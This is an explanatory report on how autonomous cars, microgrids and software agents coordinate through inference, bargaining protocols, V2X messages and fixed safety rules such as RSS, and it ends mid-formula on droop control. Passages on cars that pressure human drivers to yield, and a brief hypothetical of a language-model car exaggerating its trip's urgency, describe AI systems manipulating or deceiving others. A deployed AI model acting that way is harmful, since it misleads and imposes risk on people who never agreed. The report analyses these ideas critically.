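Suppose both cars edge into the gap and stop nose to nose, so that one has to reverse. Both lose time while they wait, and the car that reverses loses another 5 seconds. This is a war of attrition, in which waiting harms both sides and the first to give up loses. No fixed waiting time is stable, because if A always gave up after 3 seconds, B would wait slightly longer.

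In the symmetric equilibrium, each car gives up at a random moment. A car that holds out for a short time dt loses dt seconds, but saves 5 seconds if the other car gives up during that time. If the other gives up at a rate r, this has probability r × dt, so the expected loss and saving are equal when r is 1/5 per second. Each car would hold out for 5 seconds on average if the other never gave up, so the first of the two gives up after 2.5 seconds on average. Each car therefore loses an average of 2.5 seconds by waiting and has an even chance of losing 5 more by reversing, for an average total of 5 seconds. It would have lost the same by reversing at once, so the waiting cancels the whole benefit of going first.

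Two copies of the same program may not manage even this. If both cars wait exactly 3 seconds and then reverse, they clear the gap but neither goes through it, and if both then move forward, they meet again. Independent random delays would break the tie, as long as the cars do not generate the same "random" numbers. Small differences on real streets, such as which car is closer, can also break it. Soni and Fox point out that if both sides had exact positions, the closer one could always go first and there would be no game. But sensor errors can lead each car to calculate that it is the closer one.

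### Planning for the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave driverless cars an early way to plan for their own influence. They noted that cars which predict other drivers' paths and then stay out of the way tend to drive defensively and are hard for others to read. Their car instead chooses its actions u_R to maximise

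R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)),

where x is the current situation, R_R is the car's payoff, and u_H* is the action that would be best for the human driver in response to u_R. The researchers learned the human's payoff from examples of driving. Because u_H* depends on u_R, the car can compare plans by the reactions they would cause.

Their car found several such plans without any rules for signalling. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. In an example on Sadigh and colleagues' poster, the car merges behind the human if it treats them as a moving obstacle, but ahead if it predicts that they will brake. A user study suggested that the car could change what people did.

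The same approach can let a car learn about a driver by acting. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had the car probe a driver's style or attention, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. The car earned a reward both for making progress and for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. Probing worked significantly better than passively watching.

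These planners treat the encounter as a leader–follower game, in which one side moves and the other responds. At the narrow gap, if A leads, it can go and expect B to yield. Moving in sequence can also save time overall. A survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes roundabout simulations in which vehicles did better choosing in sequence than simultaneously, because they avoided deadlocks and unnecessary waiting. But the model does not determine which car leads, and if both plan as leaders, both will go.

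Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, considers merges into gaps shorter than the car, where a driver who waits for an opening may never get one. The car proposes to go first by making it more dangerous for the other driver to continue, and the other driver accepts by backing off. In simulated traffic with gaps averaging 2.4 metres, a car 4.8 metres long took about 15 seconds to merge.

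Isele's car must always keep an exit, such as slowing down and returning to its lane, in case the other driver does not yield. This is sensible, but it means the car can still back down, unlike a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The car's bluff works only while the other driver is unsure whether it will back down.

### Persuasion and signals in simulation

In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) tested how far a car could change another driver's intention. Two simulated vehicles approach an intersection from about 20 metres away at about 4 metres per second, and the first to reach the line has priority. The simulated human driver starts either as a leader, who expects the other to yield, or as a follower, who chooses the action with the best worst case. The driver watches the car, estimates its role,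 and may switch to the opposite role. The car plans its movement in two stretches, one before this possible switch and one after it.

When the car used the basic leader–follower model without persuasion, a driver who started as a leader arrived first in all 1,000 runs. The table shows what happened when the car used the persuasive planner against such a driver, with 1,000 runs per row. "Willingness" is the probability that the driver switches roles after concluding that the other role makes more sense.

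| Driver's true willingness | Willingness assumed by the car | Car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |

None of the runs ended in a collision. The sudden drop to zero comes from a safety rule that allows the car's plan at most a 2% risk of coming too close. Once the car estimates a 5% chance that the driver will not give way, it stops trying to persuade them. Real drivers are rarely 98% predictable, so a car with this rule might seldom bargain. The results also favour the method because the simulated driver follows the same kind of model that the car uses to predict people. They show who arrived first, but not whether the pair saved time.

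Persuasion helps the driver who uses it, but signals can help both drivers. In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024) simulated lane changes between drivers who care only about their own comfort, safety and time. A driver in the main lane allows or blocks a merge, and the joining driver then merges or waits, without knowing whether the other driver is distracted or would retaliate against an unwelcome merge by tailgating.

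The researchers ran the same 30,000 encounters under three conditions. The joining driver received no signals in the first, read the other car's acceleration in the second, and also received explicit signals such as eye contact and gestures in the third. The table gives the results for drivers who did not know each other's preferences and limits. Mismatches are cases where one driver allowed a merge and the other waited, or one blocked and the other merged anyway.

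| | No signals | Acceleration | Acceleration and explicit signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 358 | 346 | 322 |
| Near misses | 63 | 74 | 74 |
| Crashes | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Main-lane driver's average payoff | −1.154 | −1.085 | −1.017 |
| Joining driver's average payoff | −0.967 | −0.909 | −0.827 |

Both drivers had statistically significant gains in payoff. Near misses rose, perhaps because better-informed drivers took more chances. There were five fewer crashes, but crashes were too rare for this to be strong evidence. When the drivers knew each other's preferences and limits, explicit signals added no significant benefit beyond acceleration.

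Bitar and colleagues conclude that cooperative communication can arise from selfish motives. Their simulation supports only part of this conclusion, because it fixes how honest the signals are. In the simulation, attentive, cooperative drivers threaten 10% of the time and attentive, vengeful ones 80% of the time, regardless of what would benefit them most. The main-lane driver gains when the joining driver believes these signals. But a driver free to choose might gain more by always threatening, and then joining drivers would have no reason to believe the threats.

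### Learning to push in front

Other road users also learn from a car's past behaviour, and they can exploit a reputation for caution. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that pedestrians now give way to cars, even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car will be neither, and it will obey the law. Once pedestrians know this, they can step out whenever the car has room to brake. In the narrow-gap game, B goes every time because it knows that A will yield, and A loses 5 seconds each time. One such delay hardly matters, but a steady stream of pedestrians could hold the car indefinitely. Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). He also expects driverless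 cars to cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

Some evidence supports this. In Soni and Fox's experiment, the operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same effect in recordings made by Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained when they compared vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

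This does not show that drivers were exploiting the Waymos. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common in front of a Waymo (9.1% compared with 14.4%). Drivers cutting in were also typically pulling away from the Waymo, going a median of 6.9 kilometres per hour faster. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe drivers' intentions, and that the large gaps Waymos leave may encourage people to merge.

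Exploitation also depends on people recognising the car. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a finding that human drivers responded differently to automated vehicles only when they could identify the vehicles by sight. An unmarked car might therefore be exploited less, but pedestrians would lose the assurance that it would stop.

### How assertively robotaxis drive

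Waymo's robotaxis no longer yield at every opportunity. By mid-2025, they had begun rolling forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian had fully cleared the road, according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2025). That December, a Waymo product director told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". The director said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco (Bindley, 2025). *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Waymos will also now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

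These changes address Millard-Ball's prediction that driverless cars would be unable to stand their ground. So far, they have not brought a visible rise in serious crashes. Waymo (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Human drivers' mistakes seem to have caused most of the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026). These figures do not isolate the effect of assertiveness, because the mileage includes earlier, more cautious driving and the software has changed in many other ways.

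Crash totals also leave out people who jump out of the way in time. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. An assertive car saves its passenger time partly by imposing risk on people who never agreed to it and who would suffer most in a collision. Even a tiny risk adds up across a fleet. In the one-choice version of the narrow-gap game, with a crash loss of 10,000 seconds, both sides go about once in a million encounters. If Waymo's cars had met one such gap per mile and both sides had played this way, the cars would have had about 220 collisions.

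One reply is to make the car consider the inconvenience it causes others. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) proposed adding courtesy to the car's objective and found that it helps explain how people drive. A courteous car can still influence other drivers, but it has less reason to alarm someone to save a second. The car's assertiveness can also depend on what the other driver does. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a car that responds to other drivers according to familiar social norms. In a virtual-reality simulator, people had better experiences with it than with cars that always yielded or never did.

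## The case for negotiating through a protocol

A driver who edges into a gap is making a crude offer. The other driver has to work out what it means, and may have to brake hard if they get it wrong. Supporters of negotiation argue that agents that can exchange messages should instead state their offers explicitly, through an agreed protocol.

Agents can negotiate without a common controller or shared goals. Each accepts an offer if it is better than what the agent would get otherwise. A microgrid can decide whether to sell its neighbour power at 3 p.m. based on the price offered, without inferring why the neighbour wants it. The agreement covers one trade or manoeuvre, after which the parties act independently again.

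The parties also need a reason to keep their word. At the narrow gap, an agreement is self-enforcing because once the cars have agreed that A goes first, yielding is B's best response. Microgrids can rely on meters and contracts to enforce theirs.

### Dividing $16

Suppose a microgrid has 100 kilowatt-hours to spare. The utility would pay it 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a neighbouring microgrid would otherwise buy the same amount from the utility at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using the line between them costs $4, which the buyer pays. If they fail to agree, the seller earns $5 and the buyer spends $25. The surplus from trading directly is $25 − $5 − $4 = $16, and any payment to the seller between $5 and $21 leaves both better off.

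In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such agreements. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs from an agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

considering only agreements that leave neither party worse off. If the buyer pays the seller P dollars, the product is (P − 5)(21 − P), which is largest when P is 13. Each side gains $8, and the seller receives 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. A payment of $10 would give gains of $5 and $11, with a product of 55 instead of 64. Maximising the sum of the gains would not settle the price, because the sum is $16 at every price.

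Nash derived the product from four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** measuring one party's payoff in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

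Only the product rule satisfies all four axioms. To see why, we can rescale each party's gains so that the agreement with the largest product gives each a gain of 1. Nash assumed that the parties can also average any two agreements, for example by tossing a coin, so no possible agreement has a total gain above 2. In a larger problem where every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less is possible, the first two axioms select a gain of 1 each, because that problem is symmetric. Returning to the original problem removes only alternatives that the parties did not choose, so the answer stays the same.

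The coin toss matters at the narrow gap, where the cars can't easily pay each other. Suppose that without an agreement each would choose at random and lose about 9.5 seconds, as in the one-choice game. If they agree that A goes first, A gains 9.5 seconds and B gains 4.5, for a product of 43. A fair coin toss gives each an average gain of 7 seconds, for a product of 49, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin. The cars' computers can do this by radio. Each picks a 0 or a 1 and sends it in a locked form that it cannot alter later. They then unlock both numbers, and A goes first if they match.

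The solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the seller could store its power in a battery and save 11 cents per kilowatt-hour that evening, the surplus would shrink to $10 and the seller would receive 16 cents instead of 13. A seller that only pretended to have a battery would get the same price if the buyer believed it.

### When new options make one side worse off

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last of Nash's axioms. To see why, suppose microgrids A and B share a battery and cannot pay each other. They can follow any of three schedules, or alternate between them. The first saves A $100 a month and B nothing, the second saves B $100 and A nothing, and the third saves each of them $75. The Nash solution is the third schedule. An upgrade then allows a fourth schedule, which saves A $100 and B $70. For any given amount that A saves, B can now save at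 least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to the fourth schedule, so B saves $5 a month less than it did before the upgrade.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with one that rules this out by requiring that a party not end up worse off when its options improve at every level of the other's gain. Their solution first finds the most each party could gain without making the other worse off than at the disagreement point. It then chooses the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of that maximum. After the upgrade, either microgrid could save at most $100, so the solution gives them equal savings. Each saves $76.90 if they use the new schedule about 77% of the time and the schedule that favours B for the rest.

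In the $16 trade, either side could take the whole surplus, so both solutions give each side $8. They differ if a regulator caps the seller's price at 15 cents. The seller can then gain at most $10, while the buyer can still gain $16. The Nash price remains 13 cents, because the cap rules out only prices that the parties would not have agreed on. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the surplus in the ratio 10 to 16, which gives the seller $6.15 and lowers the price to about 11.2 cents. Reasonable people could defend either price, so rival companies would have to choose a solution before their machines started bargaining.

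### Taking turns

These solutions specify an outcome but not how two self-interested parties would reach it. Ariel Rubinstein supplied a procedure in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). One party proposes a division of the surplus. The other accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round, and they take turns until one accepts. Each party values a share less the later it arrives, as measured by a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later.

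Suppose the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.9 and the responder 0.8. Let x be the share that the first party keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second party keeps when it proposes. The responder can get y by waiting a round, which is worth 0.8y to it now, so it accepts any offer of at least that much. The first party offers exactly that, so x = 1 − 0.8y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − 0.9x. Combining the two equations gives

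x = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.28,

or about 71%. If the seller is the first proposer in the $16 trade, it gains $11.43, and the buyer accepts the remaining $4.57 at once.

In this example, patience helps more than going first. The less patient party would keep only 36% even if it made the first offer. Between two parties with discount factors of 0.99, the proposer would take 50.3%, and as the rounds become shorter the division approaches the Nash solution. Software can exchange offers in milliseconds, so who goes first should matter little, but differences in patience would still matter. If the rounds became very short and the parties' relative impatience stayed the same as in the example, the more patient one would still take about 68%.

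The immediate agreement depends on each side knowing how patient the other is. A buyer that seems desperate for power will get a worse offer, so it has a reason to hide its urgency.

### Who should concede?

In a concession protocol, both sides make offers at the same time. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described a standard version for software agents in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). If one side's offer gives the other at least as much as the other asked for, they have a deal. Otherwise, each must either repeat its offer or offer the other more. If neither concedes, the negotiation fails.

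Each side would like the other to concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested in 1930 that the side with more to lose from a breakdown should give way. Each side calculates its risk limit:

(gain from its own offer − gain from the other side's offer) / gain from its own offer.

A side's limit is the highest probability of a breakdown that it would accept to hold out for its own offer. The side with the lower limit concedes just enough that the other side then has the lower limit. The table applies this rule to the $16 trade, in whole cents per kilowatt-hour.

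| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Seller's risk limit | Buyer's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.83 | Seller |
| 16 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.58 | Buyer |
| 16 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Seller |
| 14 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Buyer |
| 14 | 13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | Seller |
| 13 | 13 | – | – | Agreement |

The buyer and seller arrive at the Nash price because the side with the lower risk limit is always the one whose offer has the smaller product of gains. At the start, the product is 14 × 2 = 28 for the seller's offer and 4 × 12 = 48 for the buyer's. Each concession produces an offer with a larger product, until no larger one is available.

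Zeuthen's strategy is easy to program, but each side needs to know the other's gains as well as its own. A seller could also refuse to concede when its turn came, hoping the buyer would concede instead to save the deal.

### Three microgrids and a clearing house

Wang and Huang (2016), in *Incentivizing Energy Trading for Interconnected Microgrids*, showed how several microgrids can reach the Nash bargaining solution while keeping most of their information private. Each microgrid in their model has wind turbines, a battery and customers who can shift some of their demand. Its disagreement point is its lowest possible cost if it trades only with the main grid. The microgrids choose the next day's trades and payments to maximise the product of their savings.

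Wang and Huang proved that the microgrids can solve their bargaining problem in two steps. The microgrids first find the trades that minimise their total operating cost, regardless of who benefits, and then choose payments that give every trading microgrid the same saving. This works because payments between microgrids cancel out, so they do not affect the total cost.

In each round of the first step, every microgrid uses a set of provisional prices to work out its own cheapest plan, and reports only how much it would trade with each neighbour. A program called the virtual clearing house compares the reports. For example, if one microgrid bids to buy 8 units of energy and its neighbour offers to sell 4, the clearing house first sets a target of 6 and raises the price. The buyer then tends to ask for less and the seller to offer more, and the rounds continue until their reports match. The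 microgrids settle the payments in the same way.

The scheme is not fully decentralised, because it uses a clearing house. But the clearing house gives no orders and has no access to information about a microgrid's battery or its customers' demand. Each update to a trade uses reports from only two microgrids, so those two could do the calculation themselves.

The researchers simulated three microgrids, using the wind at three places in Hong Kong on one day in January 2013.

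| | Microgrid 1 | Microgrid 2 | Microgrid 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | 243.8 | 607.0 | 787.0 | 1,637.8 |
| Operating cost with trading | 296.5 | 377.4 | 748.6 | 1,422.4 |
| Payment to the others | −124.5 | 157.8 | −33.4 | 0.0 |
| Final cost with trading | 172.1 | 535.2 | 715.2 | 1,422.4 |

Trading reduced the total cost by 13.2%. The first microgrid's operating cost rose, because it sent its neighbours wind power that it would otherwise have sold to the main grid, but the payments more than made up for this. Each microgrid saved about 72, which was 29.4% of the first one's original cost and 9.1% of the third's.

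One windy day is weak evidence about a typical year, and the model omits energy lost on the lines. Dividing the savings equally among three parties is also a problem, because the Nash solution compares the full agreement only with no agreement at all and leaves out deals between two of the three. If the first two microgrids could save more than about 144 by trading only with each other, both could do better by leaving the third out.

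### Why agree on quantities as well as prices?

Announcing a good price and letting everyone respond to it can fail when there are batteries, as Lee, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pricing and Energy Trading in Peer-to-peer Zero Marginal-cost Microgrids*. In their example, the price of power over five hours is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1. A battery owner should charge early and sell in the third and fourth hours, but has no reason to prefer charging in the first hour or the second because the price is the same. If every owner picks the same hour, demand may exceed supply in that hour even though the prices are optimal.

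Lee and colleagues let neighbours with solar panels and batteries negotiate over both quantity and price. Some agents propose quantities for each hour, others reply with prices, and they revise their offers until they agree. None has to reveal how much it values electricity. The researchers proved that two agents trading in a single period would reach the best possible outcome. They also simulated 1,200 more complicated cases, with up to 10 agents and 24 periods. The agents reached agreement in every case, usually after tens or hundreds of rounds. The total benefit was on average within 0.1% of the best that an all-knowing controller could achieve, and 8% below it in the worst case. These results are strong evidence that the procedure works when everyone follows it, but the simulations did not test what a selfish agent could gain by departing from it.

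Households can also negotiate without money. In *Automated Peer-to-peer Negotiation for Energy Contract Settlements in Residential Cooperatives* (Chakraborty, Baarslag and Kaisers, 2019), software agents arrange loans of energy between homes that have solar panels and batteries. A contract specifies the amount of energy and the time until the borrower returns it. For example, a home with a full battery might lend 2 kilowatt-hours at noon and get them back at 7 p.m. Each agent judges a contract by how much energy its battery would waste in charging and discharging, and by how self-sufficient the home would remain. Each agent keeps its weights on these two criteria private.

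Having two terms makes agreement easier, because a home that cares little about the return time can accept a worse one in exchange for a better amount. The agents negotiate in pairs, with no central operator. In an earlier version, agents chose partners at random and about 20% of negotiations failed, so Chakraborty and colleagues had the agents learn which neighbours were compatible. In simulations using real household data, negotiation increased both the sum and the product of the homes' benefits, compared with each home managing its battery alone. The model limits how much power two homes can exchange but does not simulate how power flows through the rest of the network.

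### What cars can tell one another

Vehicles have seconds to reach an agreement, so standards bodies have defined short messages for particular purposes. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) distinguishes sharing one's state, sharing one's intent and seeking agreement on a plan. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Agreement-seeking cooperation* sums up the last two as "What I plan to do" and "What I want you to do". The table sorts the main V2X messages by these categories.

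| Purpose | Message | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Basic Safety Message (US), Cooperative Awareness Message (Europe) | The sender's position, speed and heading |
| Awareness | Decentralized Environmental Notification Message | A warning about a hazard |
| Awareness | Collective Perception Message | Objects that the sender's sensors have detected |
| Intended manoeuvre | Intent message | The sender's planned path for the next few seconds |
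| Request and answer | Request, Response, Confirmation and Status messages | A proposed manoeuvre, its timing and each side's agreement |

The messages in the last two rows belong to the manoeuvre coordination services that SAE and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, have been developing. The boundaries between the rows are not strict. ETSI has also decided to let newer Cooperative Awareness Messages include the sender's planned path, according to *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025).

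That study measured how much it helps to know other vehicles' plans. In its highway simulations, a car that wants to change lanes asks another to slow down and make room. When cars assumed that their neighbours would hold a constant speed, 57% of these attempts succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in heavier traffic. With intent-sharing, 85% and 79% succeeded.

The comparison favors intent-sharing. The researchers represented shared plans by predicting vehicles' paths with the same models that moved the vehicles in the simulator, which made the plans unusually reliable. Assuming constant speed is also a weak way to predict motion, so cars using the inference methods described earlier might have closed some of the gap. Even so, a car that shares its planned path gives others information about its intention that they could otherwise only guess.

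### Asking for a gap

*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by the same group, describes the exchange. Vehicles broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. A car that needs help sends a Request every 100 milliseconds, naming the other car, the manoeuvre, and its start and finish times. If the other car accepts, it sends a Response. The first car then sends a Confirmation, the second replies with a Status message, and both keep sending these messages until the manoeuvre ends. A car can refuse by carrying on as before and sending its usual message. If half a second passes without an answer, the request lapses. The manoeuvre must finish within eight seconds.

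In the simulated lane change, the car that agrees to make room brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second, slowing by about 7 kilometres per hour. The other car moves over once there is enough room. In earlier designs, the requesting car could ask only the car immediately behind it in the target lane. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also let it try vehicles further back, and between 20% and 30% of its requests went to the second car. This increased the number of successful lane changes without lowering the success rate. Considering a third or fourth car added almost nothing.

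The exchange has the form of a negotiation but involves very little bargaining. The helping car gets nothing in return and makes no counteroffer. It might refuse because it is already helping another car, but the simulation does not include refusals made simply to avoid slowing down. Cars from rival companies may be less willing to help. One solution would be for the requesting car to pay. In a hypothetical example, a lane change saves the requester 12 seconds and delays the other car by 2. If both companies value a second equally, the Nash solution is a payment worth 7 seconds, which leaves each side 5 seconds better off. If the requester could ask a second car instead, the first could not demand as much.

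### Standards in 2026

SAE published the first edition of its *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* in March 2023. ETSI followed with a preparatory study, *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), but had not finished its standard, TS 103 561, by mid-2026. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026), a paper on cancelling a manoeuvre that cars have already agreed on, still cites draft 0.0.9. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues point out that neither body specifies how a car should choose which vehicle to ask.

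Engineers have begun building systems around the draft. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) describes a practical implementation for cars cutting in. But there seems to be no public record of rival companies' cars negotiating manoeuvres in ordinary traffic. A survey of about 400 publications, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that researchers still test cooperative driving mainly in simulation and on prepared datasets. Hu and colleagues consider direct V2X communication mature enough to deploy, but add that a car's planner must still turn another car's message into safe movement. Crowded radio channels, outdated messages and malicious senders can interfere with that step.

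### Cars that negotiate in words

A fixed set of messages cannot cover every situation, and human drivers cannot read them. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that ordinary language would let vehicles explain their intentions to one another and to people, whatever their make, sensors or software.

In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system around a small language model. Cars whose planned paths conflict form a group and take turns proposing what each should do. After each round, an evaluator running on one of the cars scores the plan for safety, efficiency and agreement, and the cars use its criticism in the next round. A separate, faster program keeps driving the cars while they negotiate. The researchers tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, each with two to eight cars on conflicting routes.

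It completed 80% of the tasks without a fault, compared with 72% for a method using fixed traffic rules. Nearly all of the advantage came from lane changes, where it succeeded 50% of the time and the fixed rules succeeded 25% of the time. At intersections, both methods succeeded 72% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that talking can also resolve deadlocks.

The cars' success depended heavily on how they organised the conversation. Without grouping, they kept stopping and completed none of the tasks. Adding grouping but no evaluator raised their success rate to 65%, which was still worse than the fixed rules.

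*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated cars could learn to communicate usefully. The cars used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to choose both messages and driving commands. After a failure, they discussed what had gone wrong and agreed on a strategy for next time. The table gives success rates in the three situations where the cars had to negotiate.

| | Overtaking | Merging | Leaving the highway |
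|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and silent | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Untrained and talking | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| Learned individually, silent | 37% | 84% | 67% |
| Learned through debriefing, talking | 96% | 93% | 81% |

Untrained cars drove badly with or without messages, and they did worse with messages when leaving the highway. Debriefing produced the best results, but Cui and colleagues did not test debriefed cars without messages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the messages. Speed was also an obstacle because the original system needed about 10 seconds for each decision, although a smaller model trained to imitate it needed only 0.14 to 0.20 seconds in these situations.

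The cars also had trouble interpreting one another's longer messages, and eventually settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go". This was most of the way back to a fixed protocol, except that the cars had developed it themselves. Cars from another company might settle on different words, or use the same words differently.

Both systems aim to maximise the group's total performance, so neither shows how cars would negotiate if each acted only in its own passengers' interests. Such a car could use the same fluency to exaggerate how urgent its trip is.

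## The case for rules that need no inference

Supporters of fixed rules argue that safety should not depend on inference or negotiation, because a car can misread its neighbour's intention or act on a false message. They want each agent to respond only to things it can measure, such as the distance to the car ahead or the frequency of the power supply, and to follow a rule that works whatever the other agents intend.

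The best-known rules of this kind for driving are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They concede that no car can guarantee it will never crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing to stop a surrounding car from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

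This resembles the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, but a computer needs numbers. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where you cannot see well, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* explains that, under the third rule, a car with priority must still give way to a driver who ignores that priority.

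### A gap of 40 metres

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind takes time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes fairly gently. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

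Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at no more than 8. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

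The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers. The last column gives the number of 5-metre cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if they all kept exactly that gap.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Rear car responds in 1.5 seconds | 73.4 m | 920 |
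| Rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 12.8 m | 4,040 |

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts from a safe position, and whenever the position becomes unsafe, the required response either restores the gap or stops the car before it hits anything. The car can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the calculation short even in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, built with the theorem-proving program KeYmaera X, that cars following RSS do not collide along the lane. Its method also extends the proof to code that can run in a simulator.

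The rear car does not need to infer why the front car is braking, but its safety depends on the front car not braking harder than B or rolling backwards. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared when the rear car has allowed for 8, the rear car could hit it at about 23 kilometres per hour. The rear car must also judge distances correctly and be able to brake at b, which may be impossible on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because a higher B makes the guarantee hold more often but slows traffic. They also prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules, no cars will collide.

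RSS does not determine which car goes first at the narrow gap. It requires cars approaching each other in the same lane to brake early enough for both to stop. If each is travelling at 5 metres per second, with the same values for response time, acceleration and minimum braking, they must start to respond when they are 14.5 metres apart. Both then stop safely, and neither may move towards the other. Preventing this deadlock requires a separate priority rule, such as one set by a road sign.

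### Sharing a load without messages

Power stations have long used a rule that both keeps them safe and divides work among them. On an alternating-current grid, large generators spin in step, so the frequency is nearly the same everywhere. When customers demand more power than the generators are supplying, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Any generator can therefore detect a shortage from the frequency at its own terminals.

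Under droop control, each generator raises its output in proportion to the fall in frequency. If f₀ is the normal frequency, Δf the change in frequency, P the generator's capacity and R its droop setting, its output changes by

ΔP = −(Δf / f₀) × P / R.

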